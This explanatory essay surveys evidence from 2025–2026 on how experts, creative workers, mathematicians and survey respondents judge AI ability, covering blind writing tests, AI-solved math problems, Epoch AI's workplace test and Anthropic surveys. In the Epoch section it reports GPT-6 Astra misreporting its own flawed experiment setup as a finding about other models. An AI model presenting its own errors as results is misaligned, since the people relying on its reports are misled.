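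Chen and colleagues found the same link between liking and supposed authorship in Porter and Machery's earlier poetry experiment. In that experiment, 230 people rated five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and five by human poets, including Chaucer and Shakespeare, then guessed whether a human or AI had written each one. They rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human poems 4.18, and 47% of their guesses were correct. Readers who already prefer an old model's poems to those by human poets may not notice much difference when a newer model writes better ones.

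### Faults or loyalty

Experts may give AI lower marks because they see faults that audiences miss, or because they are defending their trade. The trained writers in the fiction experiment chose fine-tuned AI 58% of the time, which they would have had no reason to do if they were only defending their trade. One writer who had picked the AI later said that "you want to always be picking the person".

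However, a judge who isn't told the source can still guess it. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted AI passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more detectable a passage was, the less trained writers liked it, while general readers did not mind. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, and three measured features of style together for about 25%. The rest could come from faults that nobody measured, or from writers recognising AI writing and marking it down. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the clues to authorship, so the writers' change of preference fits either explanation.

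An experiment could test whether experts mark AI writing down for its faults or because they believe an AI wrote it. It would add human passages that have typical AI faults, and ask judges after each choice who they think wrote each passage. If experts gave those human passages low marks while believing a human wrote them, they would be reacting to the faults.

The experts' agreement suggests that they were judging something real in the text. But almost all of them had attended the same kind of writing programme, and some told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that these programmes push students towards a particular way of writing. Their agreement shows that they share a standard, but other readers may want something else.

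The evidence that training helps people see faults in pictures is mixed. The artists in the blog test had a six-point advantage. But in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six pairs of paintings, each a human original and an AI counterpart, and found that accuracy did not rise steadily with art education. Participants picked out the AI painting 54.9% of the time, and of the three education groups, only people with some art background did better than chance. Six pairs are a small sample, and spotting AI is a different skill from judging quality.

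The experts probably see faults in writing that many readers miss, and prejudice may have further lowered their marks for prompted AI.

A blind test can show which text or picture people prefer without knowing who made it, but not which they would prefer if they knew. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychology, found that people evaluate a work differently when they learn about its artist, the intention behind it or the skill it required. In the poetry experiment, people who were told named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who were told an AI had. Some of that difference may be due to the poets' fame.

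Blind tests also can't settle whether authorship should matter. After learning that they had preferred AI passages, several of the trained writers said the value of writing lay in the process and the human experience behind it. This could be an excuse for an embarrassing result, or a long-held belief that the test didn't take into account. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed them only afterwards, so we can't tell which.

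### Ability and approval

Many objections to AI in creative work have nothing to do with how good it is. The artists who sued in 2023 objected that nobody had asked their permission, and a better image generator would not have resolved that objection. Morris (2026), in *VET*, proposes sorting people's opinions about AI by whether they are positive or negative, how effective people think AI is, and how fast they expect it to progress. The "resisters" described earlier, for example, are against AI but accept that it is powerful.

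Creative workers often hold such a combination of views. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 125 of them, mostly writers and visual artists, and published the results in December 2025. AI saved them time, 97% said, and 68% said it improved their work, but 70% mentioned having to manage their peers' opinions of their AI use. A voice actor said that AI had all but ended some kinds of voice work. A creative director admitted that AI had replaced a photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day. These complaints are about pay, and they would make little sense if AI did the work badly.

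All 125 interviewees wanted to stay in control of their work, but one artist estimated that the concepts were "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Visual artists were satisfied but worried, while designers were mostly frustrated. The interviews probably missed many of the strongest opponents of AI, since few of them would agree to be interviewed by an AI. The time savings are also self-reported, like those of the developers in METR's trial who thought AI had made them faster.

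A person who calls AI art slop may mean that the pictures are bad, that there are too many of them, or that companies stole the work used to train the AI. Asking people whether they like AI art would mix these complaints together. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) avoided some of this confusion by asking separately how well AI could do 14 kinds of work task and how much AI people wanted in their own jobs. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involved in their own research.

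But people were also more willing to use AI for the tasks they thought it did well. Some may have rejected it because they doubted its ability, and others may have doubted its ability because they disliked it. The survey can't show how common either was.

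## Mathematicians and other researchers in 2026

In November 2026 a mathematician and a research analyst could have reached opposite conclusions about AI, each with good evidence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Three days earlier, Epoch AI published the test mentioned above, in which none of six leading models met its standard for employees.

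### The count of solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. AI solved some of the recent ones alone, and people solved others with a lot of help from it.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, shows what one of these results can amount to. It concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. Near a large number t, roughly one number in every ln t is prime, so adding up 1/ln t for everything up to x gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. Mathematicians write the estimate as li(x) and the true count as P(x) or π(x). For a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. For larger numbers, mathematicians could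 prove only weak limits on how far off the estimate might be. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards:

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

At a million, this limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130. The hypothesis is that the interesting zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of checking could prove it. The proof covers all of them, and it turns many published results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then..." into ordinary theorems.

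djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, which measures fame better than importance or difficulty. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks by importance instead, using language models to compare the problems in pairs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems, and they covered 90 of that top 500, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. So AI's success with leading problems does not depend on counting mentions. But the ProofAtlas ranking has a task mix of its own, with 117 problems from number theory and related geometry and only eight from applied and computational mathematics.

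Counting solved problems can also mislead in other ways. Thomas Bloom's website lists the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and somebody had only now found or checked the solution. In August 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, such as Ben Green's 100 open problems, so nobody could have picked the problems to suit AI. It concluded only that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, though most of the famous results came later.

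A list of famous successes is also a poor guide to the chance that AI will solve any given problem. OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems posed, and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues rightly call this "insanely impressive", but a mathematician who read about hundreds of successes in a day should still have expected the same model to fail on a single hard problem of their own.

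Counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case and might require less understanding than a proof, made up a minority of AI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they accounted for a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, they accounted for 21%.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI ran the first round of its test in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

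Epoch graded the work by hand, on the criteria it would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The table shows average scores for the leading models in October, from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), and for their successors in November, from Hong.

| Developer | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |
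| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

If the tasks and the marking stayed the same, an Epoch employee using Claude would have seen a large improvement in about a month, while a colleague using GPT for the same work would have seen none.

The faults had little to do with technical skill. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word allowance so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read. In the November research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

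The best results came in data-centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not yet that of an employee. Hong and colleagues had found in October that models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that need judgement.

The points missing from an average score of 82% may be the hardest ones, so AI may be less than 82% of the way to doing Epoch's work. But the finding that no model passed any task depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping tasks that AI has learned to do, their tests will continue to show failure even as staff hand over more of their work to AI.

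Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, was much more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His definition leaves out most actual jobs, and he agrees that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He and Epoch may not disagree much about the model itself, since he was asking how much of an expert's work it can do, while Epoch was asking whether it could submit the result without anybody fixing it.

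Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's general index, although they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, so models with different strengths can get the same score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

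The order of the newer models reverses on a different selection of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, materials science, chip design and finance. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Whether Claude or GPT is the best model for research therefore depends on whose research is considered.

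### Why proofs came first

Some of the contrast between the mathematics and Epoch's test could come from differences between the models, since the companies solved several famous problems with models that the public couldn't use. But in one case the models were nearly the same. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of Astra had solved the ten problems with about $2,000 of computation. After its release, GPT-6 Astra failed all of Epoch's tasks, so the nature of the work must explain a good part of the difference.

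Mathematics has a great advantage because a computer can check a proof. In the proof-checking language Lean, somebody writes the theorem in formal notation and the proof as a series of steps. A small program then rejects the proof if any step does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A model can therefore fail thousands of times without taking up a mathematician's time. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Mathematicians had to read the others, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

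A success rate of 9% can be an excellent result if a checker discards the other 91%. Epoch had no such checker, so a member of staff would have had to read every report to find the good ones. Epoch also allowed only one attempt. The models are also biased towards their own work, so they can't reliably make up for the lack of a checker by choosing among their own drafts.

An open problem also comes with a goal that people have already stated, often with difficulty. Erdős left some of his problems ambiguous, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Epoch's tasks included planning an experiment and deciding what its results meant. Lean can't help with either, because it only checks whether a proof is correct, however trivial or important the theorem is.

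Mathematicians do a lot of this kind of work too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's release, Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Henry Wilton found that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly and expected it to take months to check and digest them. A count of solved problems leaves all of this out. If AI has improved less at choosing questions and explaining answers than at proving theorems, the count overstates its progress at mathematics as a whole.

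### Laboratory science

An experiment can settle a question almost as clearly as a proof, but it takes longer and costs more. In *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, Linford (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design protein shapes. A laboratory then made and tested 322 proteins based on them, and 35 attached to the intended target. Many drugs work by attaching to a target.

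The 11% success rate is close to the 9% of problems on which OpenAI released mathematical results. But a computer can discard a bad proof with very little work, whereas a laboratory had to make each of the 287 proteins that failed. Advances like this also take years to reach patients, as Tyler Cowen argued about the biosciences, so a protein designer will notice them long before a doctor does.

Most biologists probably see a more ordinary side of AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They widely use language models to review literature, write and code. A biologist who does this judges AI by much the same tasks as an office worker does, even if they call it using AI for research.

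Progress can look different even to scientists who use AI for the same purpose. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models 155 open-ended questions from six sciences, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. For each question, they kept asking for another idea until the model repeated itself or stopped making sense. GPT-4o averaged about 10 ideas per question, and the best version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 35.

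Much of the stronger models' lead came from a minority of questions on which they produced very many ideas. On others they still produced very few. Their strengths also varied by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but worse in nanoscience, while Claude did best in neuroscience and worse in fundamental physics. Two scientists who switched to the same new model could therefore have reported very different improvements.

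These models are now old. Mathur and colleagues also counted ideas without testing whether they worked. They used another language model to score whether each idea made sense, with a pass mark of only 15 out of 100. A scientist who needs one good idea might not care whether a model produces 10 or 35.

### How mathematicians changed their minds

Many mathematicians began to take AI seriously in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), some who had dismissed AI as too prone to errors then started to experiment with it. Olympiad problems are for school students and have known answers, but in Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still treated a gold medal as a good baseline for what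 to expect of AI.

The October release suddenly covered many researchers' own specialities. Xiaolei Wu, who was on holiday in China, went straight to the section on group theory and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Wu had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT, without success, and later supposed that this was because of an older model or too little computation. The failure was accurate evidence about the version Wu had used, on exactly the right kind of task, but it was a bad guide to what AI could do. Wu had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

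Wu also noticed that some people still claimed the problems solved in their own fields were not so important. They might have been protecting their pride, but they might also have been right, since specialists are best able to judge whether a famous problem is important.

The AI's methods surprised Roman Sauer. He found his favourite trick, borrowed from another branch of mathematics, in its solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". An outsider could have learned from the headlines that AI had solved the problems, but only someone with Sauer's background could have recognised the trick and seen how widely it applied. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction", and the proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later.

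These mathematicians wrote within three days of the release and chose to respond, so they may not be typical. They also described their earlier expectations from memory, and nobody had asked them to write down a forecast before the results came out.

Some of the angriest responses came from people who did not dispute what AI could do. Wilton cared about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list and compared the release to a tsunami that would wash away the community's structures. He objected that OpenAI had named no authors, bypassed the journals and not published its failure rates. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares using AI in mathematics to doping, a comparison that only makes sense if AI improves mathematicians' performance. She describes colleagues who at first had ChatGPT check a bibliography and later had it work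 out which calculation to do.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also wants AI companies to behave better, but he was impatient with people who played down the mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but argued that anyone who dwelt on this didn't understand how mathematical progress eventually leads to progress in science and technology. Even so, a person who judges AI by its practical effects would have had no reason to notice the release.

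Aaronson's expectations rose again in late November, after Anthropic released a proof about the limits of calculation. Herbst (2026) explains in *167 Years, Then a Week* that computer scientists had treated the problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

The warm-up problem, VP versus VNP, is easiest to explain with a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas get longer as the table grows, and for 20 rows and 20 columns each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when written out in full. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The conjecture was that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of steps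 needed, using only additions and multiplications, must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size. P versus NP is a similar question about everything a computer can do, which makes it much harder to rule out an undiscovered method.

Aaronson had spent years explaining to the public what quantum computers can't do, and was not known for believing hype. The night after the proof came out, he wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow, who studies the same subject, disagreed in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026). He also believes P and NP are different, but he sees no good approach to proving it and stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

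Task mix can hardly explain this disagreement, because both men are experts in the field where the new results appeared. They disagree about how much a run of solved problems helps predict whether the next one will be solved. Aaronson gives the recent pace a lot of weight, while Fortnow gives more weight to the lack of any promising approach to P versus NP, which was still open as of 3 December.

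## Claude users' estimates compared with their usage records

When Claude users say what AI can do, Anthropic can check what they have used Claude for, which outsiders usually can't. In April 2026 it launched the monthly Anthropic Economic Index Survey, in which an AI interviewer questions a small random group of users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. In June it published the first results, linked to records of what the respondents had done with Claude (Anthropic, 2026).

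For each respondent, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions from mid-May to early June, across ordinary chat, Cowork and Claude Code. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, since so few would be weak evidence of how that person used Claude. About 9,700 people remained.

In the two most relevant questions, people estimated the proportion of their tasks at work that AI could already complete without help (their *reported exposure*) and the proportion it would be able to handle in 12 months (their *anticipated exposure*). Respondents chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic scored each band at its midpoint. The figures in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* imply that the bands meet at 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%.

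In their estimates for today, about 33% of respondents chose 30–60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60–90%, and 4% chose nearly all. The Decoder's headline counts everyone in the 30–60% band, although some of them may have meant a third of their tasks. Only about 18% chose a band entirely above half for today, compared with more than 35% for the following year.

### Estimates of what AI can do today

Anthropic compared these answers with two measures of each occupation. *Theoretical exposure* is the share of its tasks that a language model could do in principle. *Observed exposure* is the share that people already do with Claude. Observed exposure is higher when people use Claude heavily for the occupation's tasks at work, and when they hand those tasks over to Claude instead of working on them with it.

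Reported exposure rose with both measures, so people in jobs where AI does more of the work also said it could do more. It also rose with the share of a person's sessions that were automated, where they gave Claude a task such as translating a document and added little or nothing themselves. Anthropic found the same pattern for the share of sessions in Claude Code.

People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. The two groups may do different tasks even when they have the same job title. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of the situation. The most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. But experienced workers may also have stricter standards,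 which would lower their estimates even if they did the same tasks as beginners.

Task mix generally predicts how capable people think AI is. Their estimates can differ without being wrong, because each person was describing their own work. For example, a translator who says 60% and a site manager who says 15% could both be right.

### The same expected gain in every occupation

Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today. The expected increase hardly varied between occupations, even though coding agents had just improved greatly.

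If E is an occupation's observed exposure, the lines that best fit the two sets of answers have roughly this form:

today = a + bE

in 12 months = a′ + bE

The slope b is almost the same in both lines, so the expected gain is about a′ − a for any E. A software engineer and a construction manager expected AI to take on about the same extra share of their tasks. The lines were also parallel when Anthropic used theoretical exposure, and the expected gain was unrelated to years of experience or to how rich the respondent's country was.

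This evidence suggests that people's task mix predicts how good they think AI is at their work, but not how fast they expect AI to improve. That counts against the simple version of the idea that people's own tasks skew their view of AI's progress.

The findings don't rule out more complicated versions of the idea that people's own tasks skew their judgement of AI progress. The questions were about respondents' own jobs, so the answers can't show whether an engineer overrates AI's progress in construction. The questions were also about the future, and an engineer who saw enormous gains in the past year could still expect ordinary ones from now on.

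People who expect the same gain in percentage points can also differ in how fast they expect AI to progress. Suppose AI can do 20% of one person's tasks and 60% of another's, and both expect 15 points more. The first expects AI to take over about 19% of the tasks it can't yet do, and the second about 38%, so by that measure the person in the more exposed job expects faster progress.

### Explanations for the parallel lines

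One possibility is that AI is improving at about the same speed in most jobs, and that respondents have noticed. Anthropic describes their answers as consistent with a "rising tide" of broad improvement. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in AI's actual performance. They gave 41 language models thousands of tasks from a US government list of the work done in each occupation. People with experience of the work gave the models' answers more than 60,000 ratings out of 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

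From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on how long the task takes a person. With a few exceptions, newer models improved by similar amounts across groups of occupations. Models succeeded at 55.6% of computing and mathematical tasks, which is below their 60% success rate across all tasks. They succeeded at 49.8% of legal tasks and 69.0% of the text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

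Task mix couldn't skew anyone's judgement of pace if gains were this even across all work, but the test covered only some kinds of work. Each task had to fit into a written prompt, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words without opening files or using other software. The test therefore left out coding agents, which had impressed programmers most, and it ended before the big improvement in them that Karpathy described. It is good evidence that AI improved evenly at writing short answers, but weak evidence about other kinds of work.

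Mertens and colleagues also found a reason why programmers might see more sudden progress. In METR's software tasks, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a modest improvement can take a model from failing at most day-long jobs to finishing most of them. In the wider set of tasks, the success rate fell only about a quarter as steeply, and a better model improved a little at tasks of every length. An engineer who had seen such sudden improvement would have had some reason to forecast more of it.

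Respondents may instead have followed a rule of thumb, such as answering the first question and then going up one band. With only five bands, this could make the lines nearly parallel even if nobody knew anything about progress in their own field. Here are two invented occupations:

| Share of tasks AI can do today | Midpoint | Workers in a less exposed job | Workers in a more exposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
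| Under 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 10–30% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 30–60% | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| 60–90% | 75% | 10% | 20% |
| Over 90% | 95% | 0% | 5% |

The first occupation averages 26% and the second about 43%. If 60% of the people in every band except the top one move up one band, the averages rise by 13.5 and 14.3 points. On a chart, these similar increases would look like a shared and carefully considered forecast.

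Wide bands also distort individual answers. A person who expects a rise from 31% to 59% stays in the same band and counts as expecting no change, while a person who expects a rise from 29% to 31% counts as expecting a gain of 25 points. These errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of people, so wide bands are a poor explanation on their own. But they make it hard to tell a habit of going up a band from a real forecast. About four in ten respondents did not go up a band, so the habit can't have been universal.

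The survey runs every month, so Anthropic will be able to check the forecasts. In spring 2027, it can compare what new respondents in each occupation say AI can do for them with what people in the same occupation predicted a year earlier. If the engineers' figure has risen by 25 points and the construction managers' by five, the forecast of a uniform rise was wrong.

The respondents may also agree because they are all committed users. Bick and colleagues found that within most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI for their jobs. A construction manager who gave up on Claude after it failed would be very unlikely to appear in Anthropic's linked sample. If such people are more common in jobs where AI has improved little, leaving them out makes the occupations look more alike than they are. Committed users may also expect more progress than other people do. *The AI expectations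 gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found this difference between Anthropic's staff and US adults.

The sample also differs from the workforce in occupation and gender. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The occupational imbalance is easier to correct. If people in computing and mathematical jobs gave answers 15 points higher on average than everyone else, reducing their share from 30% to 4% would lower the overall average by about four points. This adjustment would have little effect on the parallel lines, which compare occupations with one another.

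The shortage of women probably raises the overall estimate as well. The share of women's sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower than for men in similar occupations, and people who automate less tend to report lower exposure. But reweighting cannot correct for the absence of people who stopped using Claude.

Job titles are also only a rough guide to what people use AI for. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other things. A construction manager who has Claude write spreadsheet formulas may have seen similar progress to an engineer who has it write code. Anthropic could test this by grouping people by what they did in their sampled sessions, then comparing how much improvement each group expected.

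Habit and self-selection could together have produced the parallel lines even if AI was improving at very different speeds in different fields, so the finding is weaker evidence against an effect of task mix than it first appears. But the survey gives no evidence that people in fast-moving fields expect faster progress.

### Delegation and belief

People who delegate more to Claude say that AI can do more of their work. They may have learned this by delegating, since someone who steps in at every paragraph doesn't find out whether AI could have finished the task alone. But people who already believe AI can do their work may be more willing to hand it over. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

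Beliefs can change without delegation. In an experiment described in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax advisers who received information about automation gave higher estimates of the chance that AI could automate tasks such as tax filing and payroll. They also raised their estimates for highly skilled tasks.

How much people delegate to AI can also change for reasons other than their beliefs about its abilities. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) tracked the share of Claude.ai conversations in which users gave Claude a task and let it finish with minimal back-and-forth. The share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Users are unlikely to have lost that much faith in AI within three months. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory that carries over between conversations, may have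 encouraged people to work alongside Claude instead.

Changes like this could help separate cause from effect. If a new feature led people to delegate more, and their estimates of AI's ability rose afterwards, delegation would probably be the cause. The June results can't show this, because they link each person's answers to only a few weeks of use.

The work itself could also explain both how much people delegate and how much they say AI can do. People whose tasks are easy to describe and check can delegate more, and they are right to say that AI can do more of their work. In that case, their task mix would be enough to explain their opinion, without any effect from delegation or enthusiasm.

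Even if people learn about AI by delegating to it, what they learn may be wrong. In the experiments by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, people who had just used a chatbot for easy tasks became more convinced that it was faster, although on average it saved them no measurable time.

### Job fears for oneself and for others

The people who delegated most were also the most optimistic about what AI would do to their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. But Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that the Claude users with the largest speed-ups worried more about losing work to AI. Both findings can be true, because a person can work much faster with AI without handing whole tasks over to it. The earlier survey also relied on open-ended answers.

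Anthropic also asked respondents how likely it was that, within a year, they, a peer, a junior colleague and a senior colleague would each lose a job they wanted to keep. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. Only 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job, and 38% of those gave AI as the reason. But more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60%.

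Some of this gap may reflect real differences in work, because early-career respondents themselves said AI could do more of their tasks. That doesn't explain the extra worry about peers, who presumably do similar work. Respondents may know which parts of their own job AI can't do and overlook those parts in other people's jobs. Or they may think using AI makes them safer than colleagues who don't.

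The wording may have contributed too. Some respondents may have taken "a junior colleague" to mean any one of several. If five colleagues each have an independent 10% chance of losing their job, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

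## Anthropic staff and the US public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults.

Sacher and colleagues wanted to find out why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so widely. People might disagree about how fast AI will improve, or how quickly and in what form businesses will adopt it. Anthropic's staff build and use the most advanced AI every day, so their answers show what people very close to the technology expect.

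### The two polls

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults online from 11 to 23 August, and Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report and its appendix, describes the method. The adults had chosen to join the survey panel. The researchers removed repeat respondents from 16,395 completed questionnaires and weighted the rest to match the population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income. Weighting can't make up for leaving out adults who don't use the internet. The staff came from every department, and their answers are unweighted.

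The questions about ability listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
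| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Share of my working hours AI will be able to cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

Among the adults, the two questions about future work cover only those with jobs, and the last one covers only those who use AI at work.

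Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left these answers out of the percentages. If they had counted these adults as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the 39% figure would have fallen to between 31% and 34%. The staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question.

### From answers to economic growth

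Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. These are not the respondents' own forecasts of growth. The calculation needs an answer to every relevant question, so it covers about six in ten of the adults who were asked about 2030 and about eight in ten of the staff.

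Even 5.4% is more than double the usual US growth rate. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes three scenarios from the same model. In the "substantial" one, AI does 12% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and output is 8.3% larger than without AI. In the extreme one, AI does nearly a third of the work and output is 32% larger. The typical adult's answers come close to the substantial scenario, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. So the typical adult expects AI to matter a great deal, but much less than Anthropic's staff do.

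The survey separates five kinds of belief: what AI will be able to do, how widely businesses will adopt it, how much it will do without human help, how much time it will save, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. In the appendix's breakdown, beliefs about time savings account for the largest part of the difference in growth.

A simplified calculation shows why they can matter so much. Let x be the share of work that people do with AI, and let t be the time this work takes, as a fraction of the time it took before. If everyone keeps working the same hours, then:

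gain in output = 1 / (1 − x + xt) − 1

Anthropic's model is more complicated than this, and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Share of work done with AI | Gain if tasks take 80% of the time | Gain if tasks take 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 6.4% | 29.0% |

Someone who thinks AI saves only a fifth of the time will expect little growth even if they think AI will spread to many more tasks. In the table, a stronger belief in time savings adds 13 or 23 percentage points, depending on how much work people do with AI. Each belief has a larger effect when a person also holds the other, so the share of the gap attributed to time savings depends on how the researchers divide this overlap.

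Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, but the implied growth rate had only risen from 5.4% to 5.6%. People can evidently raise their expectations of what AI might achieve without expecting much more economic growth from it.

The growth figures depend most on people's beliefs about how much time AI saves them, which are among the hardest to get right. The experienced developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and METR later raised the same problem with a different survey of Anthropic's staff. If the staff overestimate their time savings more than the public does, part of the gap between 5.4% and 17.1% comes from that error.

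### Jobs

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think that staff and the public reason about the labour market in the same way, but from different experiences of what AI can do.

An independent poll of more than 7,300 US adults in October found that the public held a similar view of jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who disagreed that AI would create more jobs outnumbered those who agreed by 30.4 points.

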